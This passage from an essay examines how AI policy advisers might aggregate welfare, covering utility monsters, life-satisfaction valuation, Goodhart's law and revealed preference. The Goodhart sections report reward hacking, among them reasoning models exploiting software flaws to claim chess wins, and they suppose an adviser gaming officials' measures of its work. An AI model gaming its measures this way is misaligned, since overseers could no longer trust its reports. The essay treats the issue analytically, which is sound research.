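Once people can differ in *k*, the arithmetic sets no upper limit on it. Suppose an adviser could divide Ana's and Ben's joint income of 110,000 dollars as it liked. The total, ln(Ana's income) + *k* · ln(Ben's income), is highest when Ben gets a share of *k*/(*k* + 1). At *k* = 1, they get 55,000 dollars each. At *k* = 1,000, Ana gets about 110 dollars a year. Ben is then a utility monster, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. A more ordinary problem for an AI adviser is that overestimating one person's *k* has the same effect, and Ben has every reason to encourage that mistake.

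Rescaling rules prevent this by limiting how much any person's numbers can vary. The best-known is the 0-to-1 rescaling mentioned earlier as a way around Arrow's theorem. With the numbers from the income curve, Ana's scores become 1 for the clinic, 0.86 for the road and 0 for the mine, and Ben's become 0, 0.21 and 1. The road wins with a total of 1.07, against 1 for each of the others. This rule, which Pivato lists as relative utilitarianism, treats Ana and Ben as having the same amount at stake, which in effect sets *k* at 4.35. The limit that guards against utility monsters therefore also erases real differences in what people have at stake, so someone facing eviction gets the same influence as someone facing a slower drive to work.

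Another rule gives everyone's numbers the same variance, the average squared distance from the person's mean. Across the three programmes this sets *k* at about 4.47, and the road again ranks first. The two rules hardly differ with three options, but they diverge with very many, and equal variance then becomes dangerous.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, an online essay about what a very powerful AI system should aim at, describes a hypothetical man who wants exactly one outcome and finds all others equally worthless. If there are *N* options and he scores his favourite 1 and the rest 0, the standard deviation of his scores (the square root of the variance) is roughly 1/√*N*. Rescaling everyone's scores to a standard deviation of 1 puts his favourite about √*N* units above the rest. For a person whose scores are spread evenly from worst to best, the full range is only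 about 3.5 units. With a million options, the man's preference therefore outweighs those of nearly 290 such people, even if his favourite is the worst option for every one of them. With about 10²¹ options, it outweighs those of eight billion. A system choosing between possible futures, or between possible designs for its own successor, would have far more options than that.

The man gets his way whatever he wants, even if he wants other people to suffer. The essay finds the same flaw in two related rules that use other measures of spread. It explains that the flaw is easy to miss because the paper discussing these rules deals mostly with one person who is unsure between several moral theories. Such a person considers few actions, and the theories rarely call for harming one another. With billions of people and a machine advising them, the machine can consider almost any action, and it is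 not rare for people to want to harm one another.

The 0-to-1 rule does better here, since the man's favourite option can never count for more than 1. But it still counts a sadist's enjoyment of someone else's pain. A designer could remove such preferences first, which Pivato calls laundering, but the designer would then be deciding which preferences should count.

Bargaining can reward cruel preferences even more. The essay discusses a version of coherent extrapolated volition in which a delegate for each person negotiates over what the AI will do, assuming that a random draw will settle the vote. If one person believes that everybody else deserves to suffer, the other delegates must offer him something to prevent that outcome. The worse the harm he wants, the more he can demand. One suggested fix would let delegates vote only for actions that leave nobody worse off, but with billions of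 people, every action, including doing nothing, leaves somebody worse off.

### Would you rather be Ana or Ben?

Harsanyi, Arrow and Sen all considered a more direct approach, in which a judge compares being one person in one outcome with being another person in another. For example, the judge might be asked whether they would rather be Ana with the clinic or Ben with the road. To answer, they have to imagine having Ana's tastes and temperament as well as her income. Philosophers call the answers extended preferences.

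Most judges would probably rather be Ben under all three programmes. That is enough for maximin, but the utilitarian sum depends on who gains more, and Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, describes a way to find out with coin tosses:

- In the first toss, heads makes you Ana with the clinic and tails makes you Ben without the road.
- In the second toss, heads makes you Ana without the clinic and tails makes you Ben with the road.

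A judge who prefers the first toss thinks the clinic adds more to Ana's life than the road adds to Ben's. A judge who is indifferent between the two tosses has in effect set *k* at 2.94.

Different judges may give different answers, and it isn't obvious whose answer to use. Harsanyi hoped that judges would agree if they knew enough, because the same psychological laws shape everybody's preferences. A judge who understood what made Ana who she is would then see her life as any other informed judge would. But those laws also shaped the judge's own preferences, and a judge who dreads hospitals may be averse to Ana's life for reasons that have nothing to do with how well it goes for her.

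Pivato supposes that people compare welfare accurately only between minds close to their own, and shows how to join these local judgements into one system, provided they are consistent with each other. For example, Ana's neighbour compares herself with Ana, a colleague compares himself with the neighbour, and the chain eventually reaches Ben. This seems more believable than assuming that one judge understands everybody. But small errors could add up, and an adviser might learn very little about *k* from a long chain.

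Extended preferences can also rank policies that change people's minds, which ordinary preferences handle badly. Pivato's examples include therapy for depression, education, and government campaigns that persuade people to want smaller families. He argues that the decision to go ahead should depend on whether the earlier or the later person is better off, not on what either of them prefers. That seems right for depression, but it also gives an optimizer a reason to change Ana's personality. If judges would rather be a cheerful woman without a clinic than Ana with one, the system can raise its score by making Ana cheerful without asking her first, and save the cost of the building.

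### Life-satisfaction surveys

Governments that want to measure welfare mostly ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is a one-point change on that scale for one person for one year. In slides published by New Zealand's Treasury, Frijters and Krekel (2022) set out a cost-benefit method in which the government maximises the expected value of these changes.

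Britain values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000, according to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal supplementary Green Book guidance* (2021). HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* explains that the lower figure keeps the unit roughly in line with the value the Treasury already placed on a year of healthy life, while the upper figure comes from estimates of what people would pay for more life satisfaction. The value still stands, and the February 2026 Green Book refers officials to the wellbeing guidance for it. When an MP asked that June about an update, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pointed to the 2021 document and announced no new one, as Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records.

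If a trial finds that a programme raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, officials count £2,600 per participant for each year. They can combine this with income weights. In one of HM Treasury's examples, a youth programme moves an unemployed person into work and raises their net income by £10,456. A weight of 2.4 for the poorest fifth raises the value of that gain to £25,094. Having a job also adds 0.46 points of life satisfaction beyond the effect of the money, worth another £5,980. The weight nearly doubles the total benefit, adding much more to it than the life-satisfaction gain does.

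Some evidence suggests that the prices aren't arbitrary. For sewage flooding inside a home, the WELLBY method gave a cost of about £145,000 per property in one English study, and asking people what they would pay to reduce the risk gave about £101,500. The Treasury suggests that the first figure is higher because it comes from people who had actually been flooded. But even though the two estimates are within 50 percent of each other, both methods could share an error about how Ana's points compare with Ben's.

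The guidance states that the studies behind it typically assume that the step from 3 to 4 adds as much utility as the step from 7 to 8, and that a one-point change means the same for everybody. The second assumption fixes *k*. If the clinic raised Ana's answer by 0.2 and the road raised Ben's by 0.1, the adviser would favor the clinic, but only because of the assumption that a point means the same for both of them.

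The wording of the questions gives some reason for doubt. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) examines how rescaling affects results from such surveys and collects questions from dozens of studies. Some ask people to place themselves on a ladder whose top is "the best possible life for you". If Ana can't imagine much beyond a secure home, she may rate her life an 8 when Ben would rate the same life a 3. People who answer this way are doing the 0-to-1 rescaling in their heads, which loses the same information about what they have at stake.

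### Can anyone average the answers?

In 2019, the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that comparisons of average happiness can fail even if everybody uses the scale in the same way.

Suppose two people in one town rate their happiness 5 and 5, and two people in another rate theirs 3 and 8. The second town has the higher average rating, 5.5, but the ratings show only the order of happiness levels, so the first town could still be happier on average. It would be if moving from 3 to 5 is a bigger improvement than moving from 5 to 8. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) explains Bond and Lang's result that researchers can't rank average happiness without either taking the numbers at face value or assuming a particular shape for the distribution of happiness. Standard statistical models that treat the ratings as categories also assume such a shape.

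Some comparisons hold however one stretches the scale. For example, if the second town answered 5 and 8, it would be at least as happy as the first at every rank. For other cases, *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) argues that researchers should compare medians. Stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle, and the usual models already estimate the median, so many published rankings still hold if readers take them as claims about the median person.

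This reply works well for research into who is happier, but it is much less useful to an adviser that has to weigh gains against losses. A system told to maximise the median in a town of 101 people could ruin the 50 least happy to please the 51st, whose happiness is the median. The Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) avoids averages in another way, by tracking the percentage of people who report low life satisfaction. Stretching the scale doesn't affect that percentage either, but a system optimizing it would gain nothing by helping anyone it couldn't lift over the cutoff.

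Researchers have also tried to learn how people use the scale. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* credits Kaiser with one approach, which uses people's memories of their past satisfaction. If Ana answered 5 last year and 6 this year, but remembers being more satisfied last year, she has probably changed how she uses the numbers. This helps to compare Ana with her earlier self if her memory is accurate, but comparing her with Ben requires a further assumption.

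*What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) asks people about the size of the steps instead. In a YouGov survey in August 2025, respondents set a dial between 0 and 100 to show how important it is to move someone up each step from 2 to 9. The researchers scaled the answers so that the step from 2 to 3 counts as 100. This tests whether the public shares the Treasury's assumption that all steps count equally, but it can't show why someone gives a later step less weight. A person who gives the step from 8 to 9 half the weight of the first may think that it adds less to a life, or that it adds just as much but happier people have a weaker claim to help. An adviser would need to know which, or it could count the same concern for the badly off twice.

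### Raising the answers without improving lives

An optimizer that maximises WELLBYs would choose the cheapest way to raise people's survey answers. The Treasury's guidance compares two imaginary support programmes for patients, which cost about £3,200 and £1,000 per WELLBY, and favours the cheaper one. Suppose a publicity campaign could persuade people that nobody in their position can expect much from life. If it cost £1 per person and raised answers by 0.01 points for a year, it would cost £100 per WELLBY, less than either programme. It would work especially well with the ladder question, because Ana would place herself on a higher rung as soon as she lowered her idea of the best life open to her.

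The guidance tells officials to put almost no trust in very small trials of trivial interventions. This protects against flukes, but a campaign to lower people's expectations would really change their answers, and a large trial would confirm the effect. People also lower their expectations without a campaign when they get used to hardship. Pivato gives the example of a happy slave, whom many of us would judge worse off than a self-pitying millionaire even if the slave feels happier.

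A further hazard is the zero point, the level at which people are indifferent between living and not living. Frijters and Krekel put it at around 2 and give the UK Treasury's threshold as 1. About 1 percent of people in Britain report a score below 2. An optimizer that measured each person's score from 2 and added up the results would count each of their deaths as an improvement. No official would read the number that way, but the objective contains nothing to prevent it, so designers would have to add that constraint.

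### How precisely the rate must be known

None of these methods gives a value of *k* that everybody must accept. Under Sen's partial comparability, an adviser needs only a range:

| Range accepted for *k* | What holds throughout |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | The clinic is best, then the road, then the mine |
| 1 to 4 | The mine is worst; the clinic and the road remain unranked |
| 1 to 6 | Nothing; all three remain unranked |

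Someone who thinks that Ben gets between half and twice as much from a raise as Ana does can rank all three programmes without deciding whether the true figure is 0.6 or 1.9. The ranking then depends on the justification for that range. The 4.47 from variance rescaling is not a reason to widen it, because the rescaling rules give people equal influence and their values of *k* are not evidence of how much anyone gains.

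Pivato generalizes this approach. He starts with the comparisons of gains that people accept, considers every utility function consistent with them, and ranks one policy above another if its total gains are larger under all of those functions. He proves that, under certain conditions, any other ranking that respects unanimous gains and treats people impartially must agree with these rankings. Someone with firmer views about how Ana's and Ben's gains compare can add further rankings but can't contradict them.

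The list helps more when one side has far more at stake than the other. Pivato thinks rough comparisons are enough for many real decisions, such as taking from the very rich to help the desperately poor, paying for disaster relief, or quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. That is plausible, but governments spend much of their time on decisions where the stakes are more even, and choosing between a clinic and a road may well be one of them.

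A range also limits what an optimizer can choose. If *k* lies between 0.5 and 2, every defensible split of the 110,000 dollars gives Ben between a third and two-thirds of it, so a system can no longer justify leaving Ana with 110 dollars. The range doesn't determine which split to choose within those limits. If the system may pick freely among unranked options, whoever controls it can make it pick the ones they like and still report truthfully that no accepted comparison counts against those choices.

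The right response to the gap depends partly on why it exists. Pivato distinguishes two explanations. There may be a true value of *k* that we don't know, in which case research could narrow the range and an adviser could reasonably assign probabilities to the values inside it. Or there may be no fact about whether the clinic does more for Ana than the road does for Ben, once the two benefits are close enough. More data would not help then, and someone with the authority to decide would have to choose between the clinic and the road.

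## What strong optimization does to an imperfect measure

A campaign that raises life-satisfaction scores by lowering people's expectations is an example of Goodhart's law. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, he observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control.

The law has exceptions. If a survey overstates everyone's life satisfaction by exactly one point, it still ranks programmes correctly, so an adviser can maximize it to any degree without harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about the scores that developers use to improve AI systems. A flawed measure causes harm when optimization selects the options whose scores are most overstated.

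### Four mechanisms

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished at least four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, lists them as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart arises when someone selects the top scorers on a noisy measure. Suppose a ministry ranks 500 schools by one year's exam results and tells the rest to copy the top ten. Those ten were probably both good and lucky that year, so their methods will work a little less well elsewhere than expected. The ministry can correct for this by discounting high scores, and *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest of the four types to address.

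A measure can also track its goal over the usual range but fail outside it, a problem called extremal Goodhart. If hospital stays range from four to seven days, the hospitals with shorter stays may well be better organized. But a health service that pushes the average down to one day will send home people who can't yet walk. This is hard to predict from past data, because few hospitals have tried one-day stays.

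In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated only because something else affects both. Well-run councils may publish longer annual reports because they have more to report, but ordering every council to write a longer report won't make any of them better run. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes an AI example, in which a reward model, a system that learns to score answers as people would, may give long answers higher scores because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting answers by those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

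Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who works to raise the measure at the expense of the goal. An employment agency paid a fee for each placement, for example, could split one job into three short ones and collect three fees. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considered this unlikely in the AI models of 2022, which were too weak for it, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger models. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites reasoning models that often exploited software flaws to register a win when told to beat a strong chess program. Agencies could game the measures an AI adviser uses, and the adviser itself could game the measures officials use to judge its work.

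### When a higher score means a worse policy

A measure can look excellent in testing and still lead a strong optimizer to the worst option. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example about chatbot answers, which works equally well for draft policies:

| Draft | How often the system writes one | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
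| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Freak | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Among the drafts the system normally writes, the correlation between score and true value is about 0.88, but the freak draft has the highest score and the lowest value. An adviser that submits the only draft it writes gets an average true value of 0.74. If it writes four and submits the one with the highest score, the average rises to 0.84, because four drafts usually include a good one and rarely a freak. With 19 drafts, the average falls back to 0.74. With 100, it drops to 0.47, because there is an 87 percent chance that at least one draft is a freak.

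El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine when this happens in general. Their model is

*measure* = *goal* + *error*,

and they begin by assuming that the error is unrelated to the goal. They then consider only the options whose measured score clears some bar. A higher bar represents stronger optimization, and its effect depends on how common very large errors are.

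To clear a bar of 3, a worthless programme with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 3, while an excellent one with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 2. The table gives the excellent programme's advantage for two kinds of error. Normal errors follow the bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1. Heavy-tailed errors follow a power law, as large incomes roughly do, so a few are enormous compared with the rest.

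| Bar | Excellent programme's chance of clearing it, as a multiple of the worthless one's: normal errors | The same, with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 290 | 1.6 |
| 30 | about 7 trillion | 1.09 |

With normally distributed errors, a higher bar increasingly favours the excellent programme. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law in this case. Among the top scorers, the correlation between measure and goal shrinks slowly towards zero, but the goal keeps rising.

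With heavy-tailed errors, programmes that clear a very high bar do so almost entirely by luck. If the goal has a maximum, its average among the selected programmes rises at first as the bar is raised, then falls back to what a random choice would have given. As this happens, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, because worthless programmes need larger errors to clear the bar and overshoot it by more on average. Among programmes that clear a bar of 3, the worthless ones score 5 on average and the excellent ones about 4.3.

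El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from this case. If the correlation between measure and goal is *ρ*, one should not use the measure to select a smaller share of the options than √(1/*ρ*² − 1). With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping about the top 49 percent and choosing among them in some other way. With 0.99, the limit is about 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, and an adviser that submits the best of ten million variants selects a far smaller share than 1 percent.

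These figures assume that the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the goal, and that the goal has a maximum. With normal errors, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 remains informative until one selects roughly the best option in 50 billion. If the goal is heavy-tailed too, because a few programmes do far more good than the rest, the harm starts only under much stronger selection, or never. In one such case, the rule of thumb gave a limit of one option in 256, but the harm began at about one in four million.

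So designers need to know how the errors are distributed, but they can't observe this for welfare. Maier and colleagues point out that if nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can plot how far the measure departs from it. Even if they could, past data would mostly show ordinary errors, while a strong optimizer selects for extreme ones.

The assumption that errors are independent of the goal is probably the least realistic one for policy. A government that lets a region fall apart may also lose the ability to count the dead there, so the worst outcomes come with the largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a similar case in which the average value of the goal falls without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption and find that normal errors remain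 fairly harmless as long as the goal varies more than the error does. But they also give an example in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and a thinner tail makes the goal fall faster. Knowing that the tails are thin is therefore not reassuring unless one also knows how the errors relate to the goal.

### Goods that the objective omits

Some objectives fail because they omit something, even though they measure everything they include without error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that optimizes only some of the goods a person cares about. The paper's example has four goods, but two are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a town's welfare is the sum of its income and its free time. Because the two compete for the same hours, assume that the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The adviser's objective includes only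 income.

| Income | Free time | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | **14.1** |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The town gains at first because it starts with little income and plenty of free time. Once the two are equal, further increases in income make the town worse off, and the last increases do the most harm. Raising income from 9.6 to 10 reduces free time by 2.8 units, and a strong optimizer still does this because free time has no weight in its objective.

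Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows that a machine that fully optimizes an objective with a missing good will eventually push welfare below any given level, however low, whichever goods the objective includes and whatever search method the machine uses. The theorem assumes that people want more of every good, that the goods compete for limited resources, and that an omitted good can fall far enough. In the table, free time can't go below zero, so the damage stops at 10. The theorem also assumes that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. That typically holds when each good becomes less valuable, or more costly to increase, as people get more of it.

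These conditions seem plausible for most of what governments manage, but the theorem's result holds only "eventually". A vaccination programme can raise both income and free time, because illness reduces both. An adviser has to trade one good for another only after it runs out of such improvements, and the theorem doesn't show how soon that happens.

One remedy is to make the machine hold every omitted good fixed, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain. In the town, though, if free time stays at 9.6, income can't rise above 2.8, so the adviser can do nothing. The machine would also need a list of everything people care about, or a way to leave those things alone without one, and if designers had the list, they could have put it in the objective.

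The other remedy is to keep revising the objective. The town would ask for more income while income is scarce, and change the instruction once the two goods are level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that welfare improves if each revision names the goods that matter most at that moment, the machine wastes nothing, and it changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise. If the machine can waste resources, the only instruction with a guarantee is to switch it off immediately. Combining the remedies leads to the best attainable outcome in their model. At each revision, the machine trades the good that currently matters most against the one that matters least and holds the others fixed.

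Governments would struggle to revise that fast. After the British probation reform, officials waited two years for data on reoffending. The model also assumes a single person who always knows which good matters most, but Ana and Ben may disagree about whether the town needs more income or more quiet.

### Means treated as ends

Income raises a further problem because people mostly want it for what it buys. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show that an objective that rewards a means even slightly can produce the worst possible result.

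Their abstract example can be put in terms of work. Ben has on average fifteen ordinary weeks, worth 0 each, before he can work a gruelling week, which is worth −1 and earns him a week's holiday worth 20. The cycle averages 17 weeks and yields 19, or about 1.1 a week. Now suppose the adviser's objective wrongly scores the gruelling week at 2, a tenth of the holiday's score. The full cycle then scores 22 over 17 weeks, or about 1.3 a week, but working gruelling weeks without taking the holiday scores 2 a week. The adviser therefore recommends that Ben work gruelling weeks forever, although each is actually worth −1.

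The mistake does so much harm because Ben can repeat the work indefinitely but can't have the holiday often. The same is often true of income, since people can usually work another hour but their children are only young once. An adviser that maximized national income would therefore tend to recommend longer hours and later retirement. Income is likely to be a better proxy for Ana's welfare than for Ben's, because she is so poor that her next dollar probably goes on food or rent the same week.

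Learning the objective from behaviour doesn't avoid the mistake. Marklund and colleagues imagine Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A common method of learning from choices assumes that people pick whatever is more rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people are instead thinking ahead, the method, given enough comparisons between single steps, scores each situation by the future it leads to. An adviser that watched Ana take a second job could conclude that she likes having two jobs.

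The severe result has been proved only for the three-state example, though Marklund and colleagues expect it to apply more widely. They cite a 2018 experiment in which an AI system learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from human feedback. It had to cross a ladder to get a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

### Health spending as a measure of need

Medical spending is a means to health, and American hospitals have used it to decide who needs care. In a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra support. The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the theory that sicker patients cost more. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses,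 partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were.

At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the gap would raise the share of enrolled patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

These errors arose even though no machine had searched through millions of options and nobody had gamed the measure. They were systematically related to race, so discounting high scores would not have corrected them, and a more accurate forecast of costs would have left the gap in place. An adviser that acted on this measure could do more damage than one that only used it to make forecasts. If the adviser's goal were to reduce medical need, and it measured need by spending, it would count closing Ana's clinic as an improvement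 in her health because spending on her care would fall.

Obermeyer's team worked with the algorithm's manufacturer and found that predicting a combination of health and cost, instead of cost alone, reduced the bias by 84 percent. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule that requires hospitals and insurers receiving federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from such tools. The rule doesn't specify what the tools should predict, so a hospital still has to recognize that cost differs from need.

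### Optimizing less

Designers who can't find a better measure can optimize their current one less strongly. In the example with freak drafts, an adviser that stopped at four drafts did better than one that wrote a hundred. The same pattern appeared in the 2022 experiments with language models, where stronger optimization of a reward model's score first improved the answers and then made them worse.

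More recently, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) found the same effect. A small language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model chose one. On school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent with all 512 answers. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent. Yu and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from the score of any answer that looked unlike the model's typical ones. With 512 answers, this raised accuracy to 81.1 percent on the maths problems and 11 percent on the reasoning tasks. Much stronger models now exist, so the absolute figures matter less than the decline. In policy, such a penalty would also count against good ideas that nobody has tried, because they too look atypical.

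An adviser can also choose at random among good options instead of taking the top one. *Embedded Agency* describes a version of this called quantilization, in which the system samples from some top share of the options it would ordinarily produce. In the example with freak drafts, a random draw from the top-scoring half has an average true value of 0.88, which is better than taking the highest-scoring draft achieves with any number of drafts. A draw from the top tenth averages 0.80, and a draw from the top 2 percent is always a freak. Sampling from the top tenth can make a rare disaster at most ten times as likely as among ordinary drafts, which is acceptable for a bad bus timetable but perhaps not for a war. Heitzig and Potham build a related form of soft optimization into their system for increasing human power.

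Weaker optimization gives up much of the benefit when the measure is better than feared. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.9, the top 1 percent of programmes by measured score are on average 2.4 standard deviations better than a typical programme, while the top half are only 0.7 better. A government that chose from the top half as a precaution against heavy-tailed errors would lose about 70 percent of the gain, and the loss would fall on the people who went without better programmes.

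It would help to know where optimization starts to do harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four patterns in true quality as optimization increases: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and immediate decline. The paper's method for finding the best setting has to be tuned on examples whose true quality is known, and no such examples exist for welfare. Watching for the first decline isn't reliable either. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations for one further type of error, which they present with caveats, the goal rises, falls and then rises to a new high. If the true pattern is immediate decline, even gentle optimization is worse than none.

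Maier and colleagues conclude that because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, developers should limit optimization on principle, for example by stopping early with a safety margin. The caution is reasonable, but nobody can measure a margin from an unknown point, so their argument supports having a limit but is little help in deciding where to put it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar position with a different argument. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes does worse than one that acts at random, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they value. Some intermediate level of optimization still beats random action, a result they call Goldilocks' Law, but the proof shows only that such a level exists.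 They assume that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, or at most something about a group of similar ones. That seems too pessimistic for policy, because a society that objects to Ana's eviction has revealed a good deal about how it would view other evictions. Marklund and colleagues also note that limiting a system's capabilities limits the good it can do and, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, suggest updating the objective during use.

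Even a well-chosen limit can fail. Developers often keep a system close to its earlier behaviour by penalizing departures from it, but Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that this isn't enough when scores are heavy-tailed, because some behaviour will always earn an arbitrarily high score and a small penalty while achieving little of true value. The people who use an adviser can also undo the limit without changing the software. A minister who dislikes a randomly sampled recommendation can keep asking for others and, after fifty requests, pick the best by whatever measure the minister prefers.

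## Revealed preference: judging people's good by their choices

An adviser that can't observe Ana's welfare can still observe what she buys, which services she uses and where she chooses to live. Many AI systems already use records like these to learn what people want. A social media feed, for example, usually treats a click or a reply as a sign that the user wanted to see the post.

The economics behind this goes back to 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers without assuming anything about their satisfaction. If Ana buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she has revealed a preference for the basket she bought. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference requires that she never also reveal the opposite preference. Two weeks of shopping can be enough to violate it:

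| | Price of a loaf | Price of a bus ride | What Ana buys for 10 dollars | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 dollar | 2 dollars | 2 loaves, 4 rides | 8 dollars |
| Week 2 | 2 dollars | 1 dollar | 4 loaves, 2 rides | 8 dollars |

In each week, Ana could have bought the other week's basket and had 2 dollars left over. Unless she sometimes prefers less to more, no fixed ranking of baskets explains both purchases. She may have shopped carelessly, or she may have needed the bus in week 1 because her sister was in hospital across town. The receipts fit both explanations. Passing the consistency test proves little about welfare either, since a smoker who buys the same cigarettes every week passes it.

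### From receipts to recommendations

Basing a policy recommendation on people's purchases requires three claims: that choices reveal what people prefer, that people are better off when they get what they prefer, and that an adviser can add up the sums different people would pay. Defenders of revealed preference often don't distinguish these claims, which fail for different reasons.

Choices don't reveal preferences when people act on false beliefs. If Ana moves into a house without knowing that its water contains lead, she has shown only that she prefers the house she thinks she is getting. To infer her preference, an adviser would also have to know what she believed.

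Sen raised a different problem in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*. People sometimes choose one option while expecting another available option to be better for them, which he called commitment. Suppose Ana turns down a better job to look after a sick neighbour. If his suffering upsets her and she helps partly to feel better, her choice may still serve her own welfare. If she helps only because she thinks she ought to, it doesn't. An economist can define her preference as whatever she chooses, but then satisfying it isn't evidence that her life goes better.

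People also choose things they wish they didn't want. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They trained one recommendation system on each kind of answer and tested both on 6,488 new participants. When the systems picked different articles for someone, 52 percent of people chose to read the one that matched their actual preferences, and 40 percent the one that matched their ideals.

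Everyone then read the article they had received. On seven-point scales, readers of the "ideal" articles enjoyed them less (3.5 against 4.0) but felt that reading had left them better off (3.9 against 3.2). The monthly price they named for the service was also about a fifth higher. A system trained on clicks would therefore have picked the articles that people valued less afterwards. Whether it would have made them worse off depends on what welfare is, because a hedonist could argue that the articles people enjoyed more were better for them.

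Other studies also find this gap. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites a randomized study from before the 2018 US election in which people who gave up Facebook reported higher well-being, although they had all chosen to use it. In a much smaller study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted reliable news but engaged with unreliable news. When asked to design feeds for an imaginary user, they built more reliable ones and found them more satisfying, though they still included entertainment.

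### Counting only unambiguous choices

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to keep using choices to judge people's good without assuming that people choose consistently. Under their rule, an adviser may rank the clinic above the road for Ana only if she never chooses the road when the clinic is available.

Suppose Ben picks a salad over a burger when he orders lunch a day ahead, but picks the burger when he orders at the counter. He never skips lunch if he can have either. The adviser can conclude that both meals are better for him than no lunch, but it can't rank the salad against the burger. This caution is sensible, and it requires no theory of what goes on in Ben's head. However, the adviser can rank fewer options when circumstances sway people's choices more easily.

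Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the adviser discard choices made under suspect conditions, for example when someone misunderstood the options. The adviser will favor the salad if it discards Ben's counter orders because he was hungry, but the burger if it discards his advance orders as wishful thinking. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, asks whether brain measurements could settle such cases. They might help show that a craving drove a choice, but Zhu argues that no measurement can determine the standard of welfare, so somebody still has to decide whether choices driven by cravings count.

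A system that controls the menu could also get around the rule. If it lets Ben order only at the counter, the record will contain nothing but burgers, and the burger will look like his unambiguous choice.

### Adding up what people would pay

Even perfectly consistent choices yield separate rankings for Ana and Ben, which the adviser must still combine. Economists usually do this by estimating what each person would pay to get or avoid each programme and adding up the amounts. The totals are the same unweighted figures as before: 600 dollars for the clinic, 2,000 for the road and 7,000 for the mine. They reverse the ranking from the logarithmic income curve.

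Adding dollars still compares one person's welfare with another's. On the logarithmic curve, an extra dollar adds one ten-thousandth of a unit to Ana's welfare and one hundred-thousandth to Ben's. To count those dollars equally, the adviser must give Ben's welfare ten times the weight:

*W* = *u*(Ana) + 10 · *u*(Ben).

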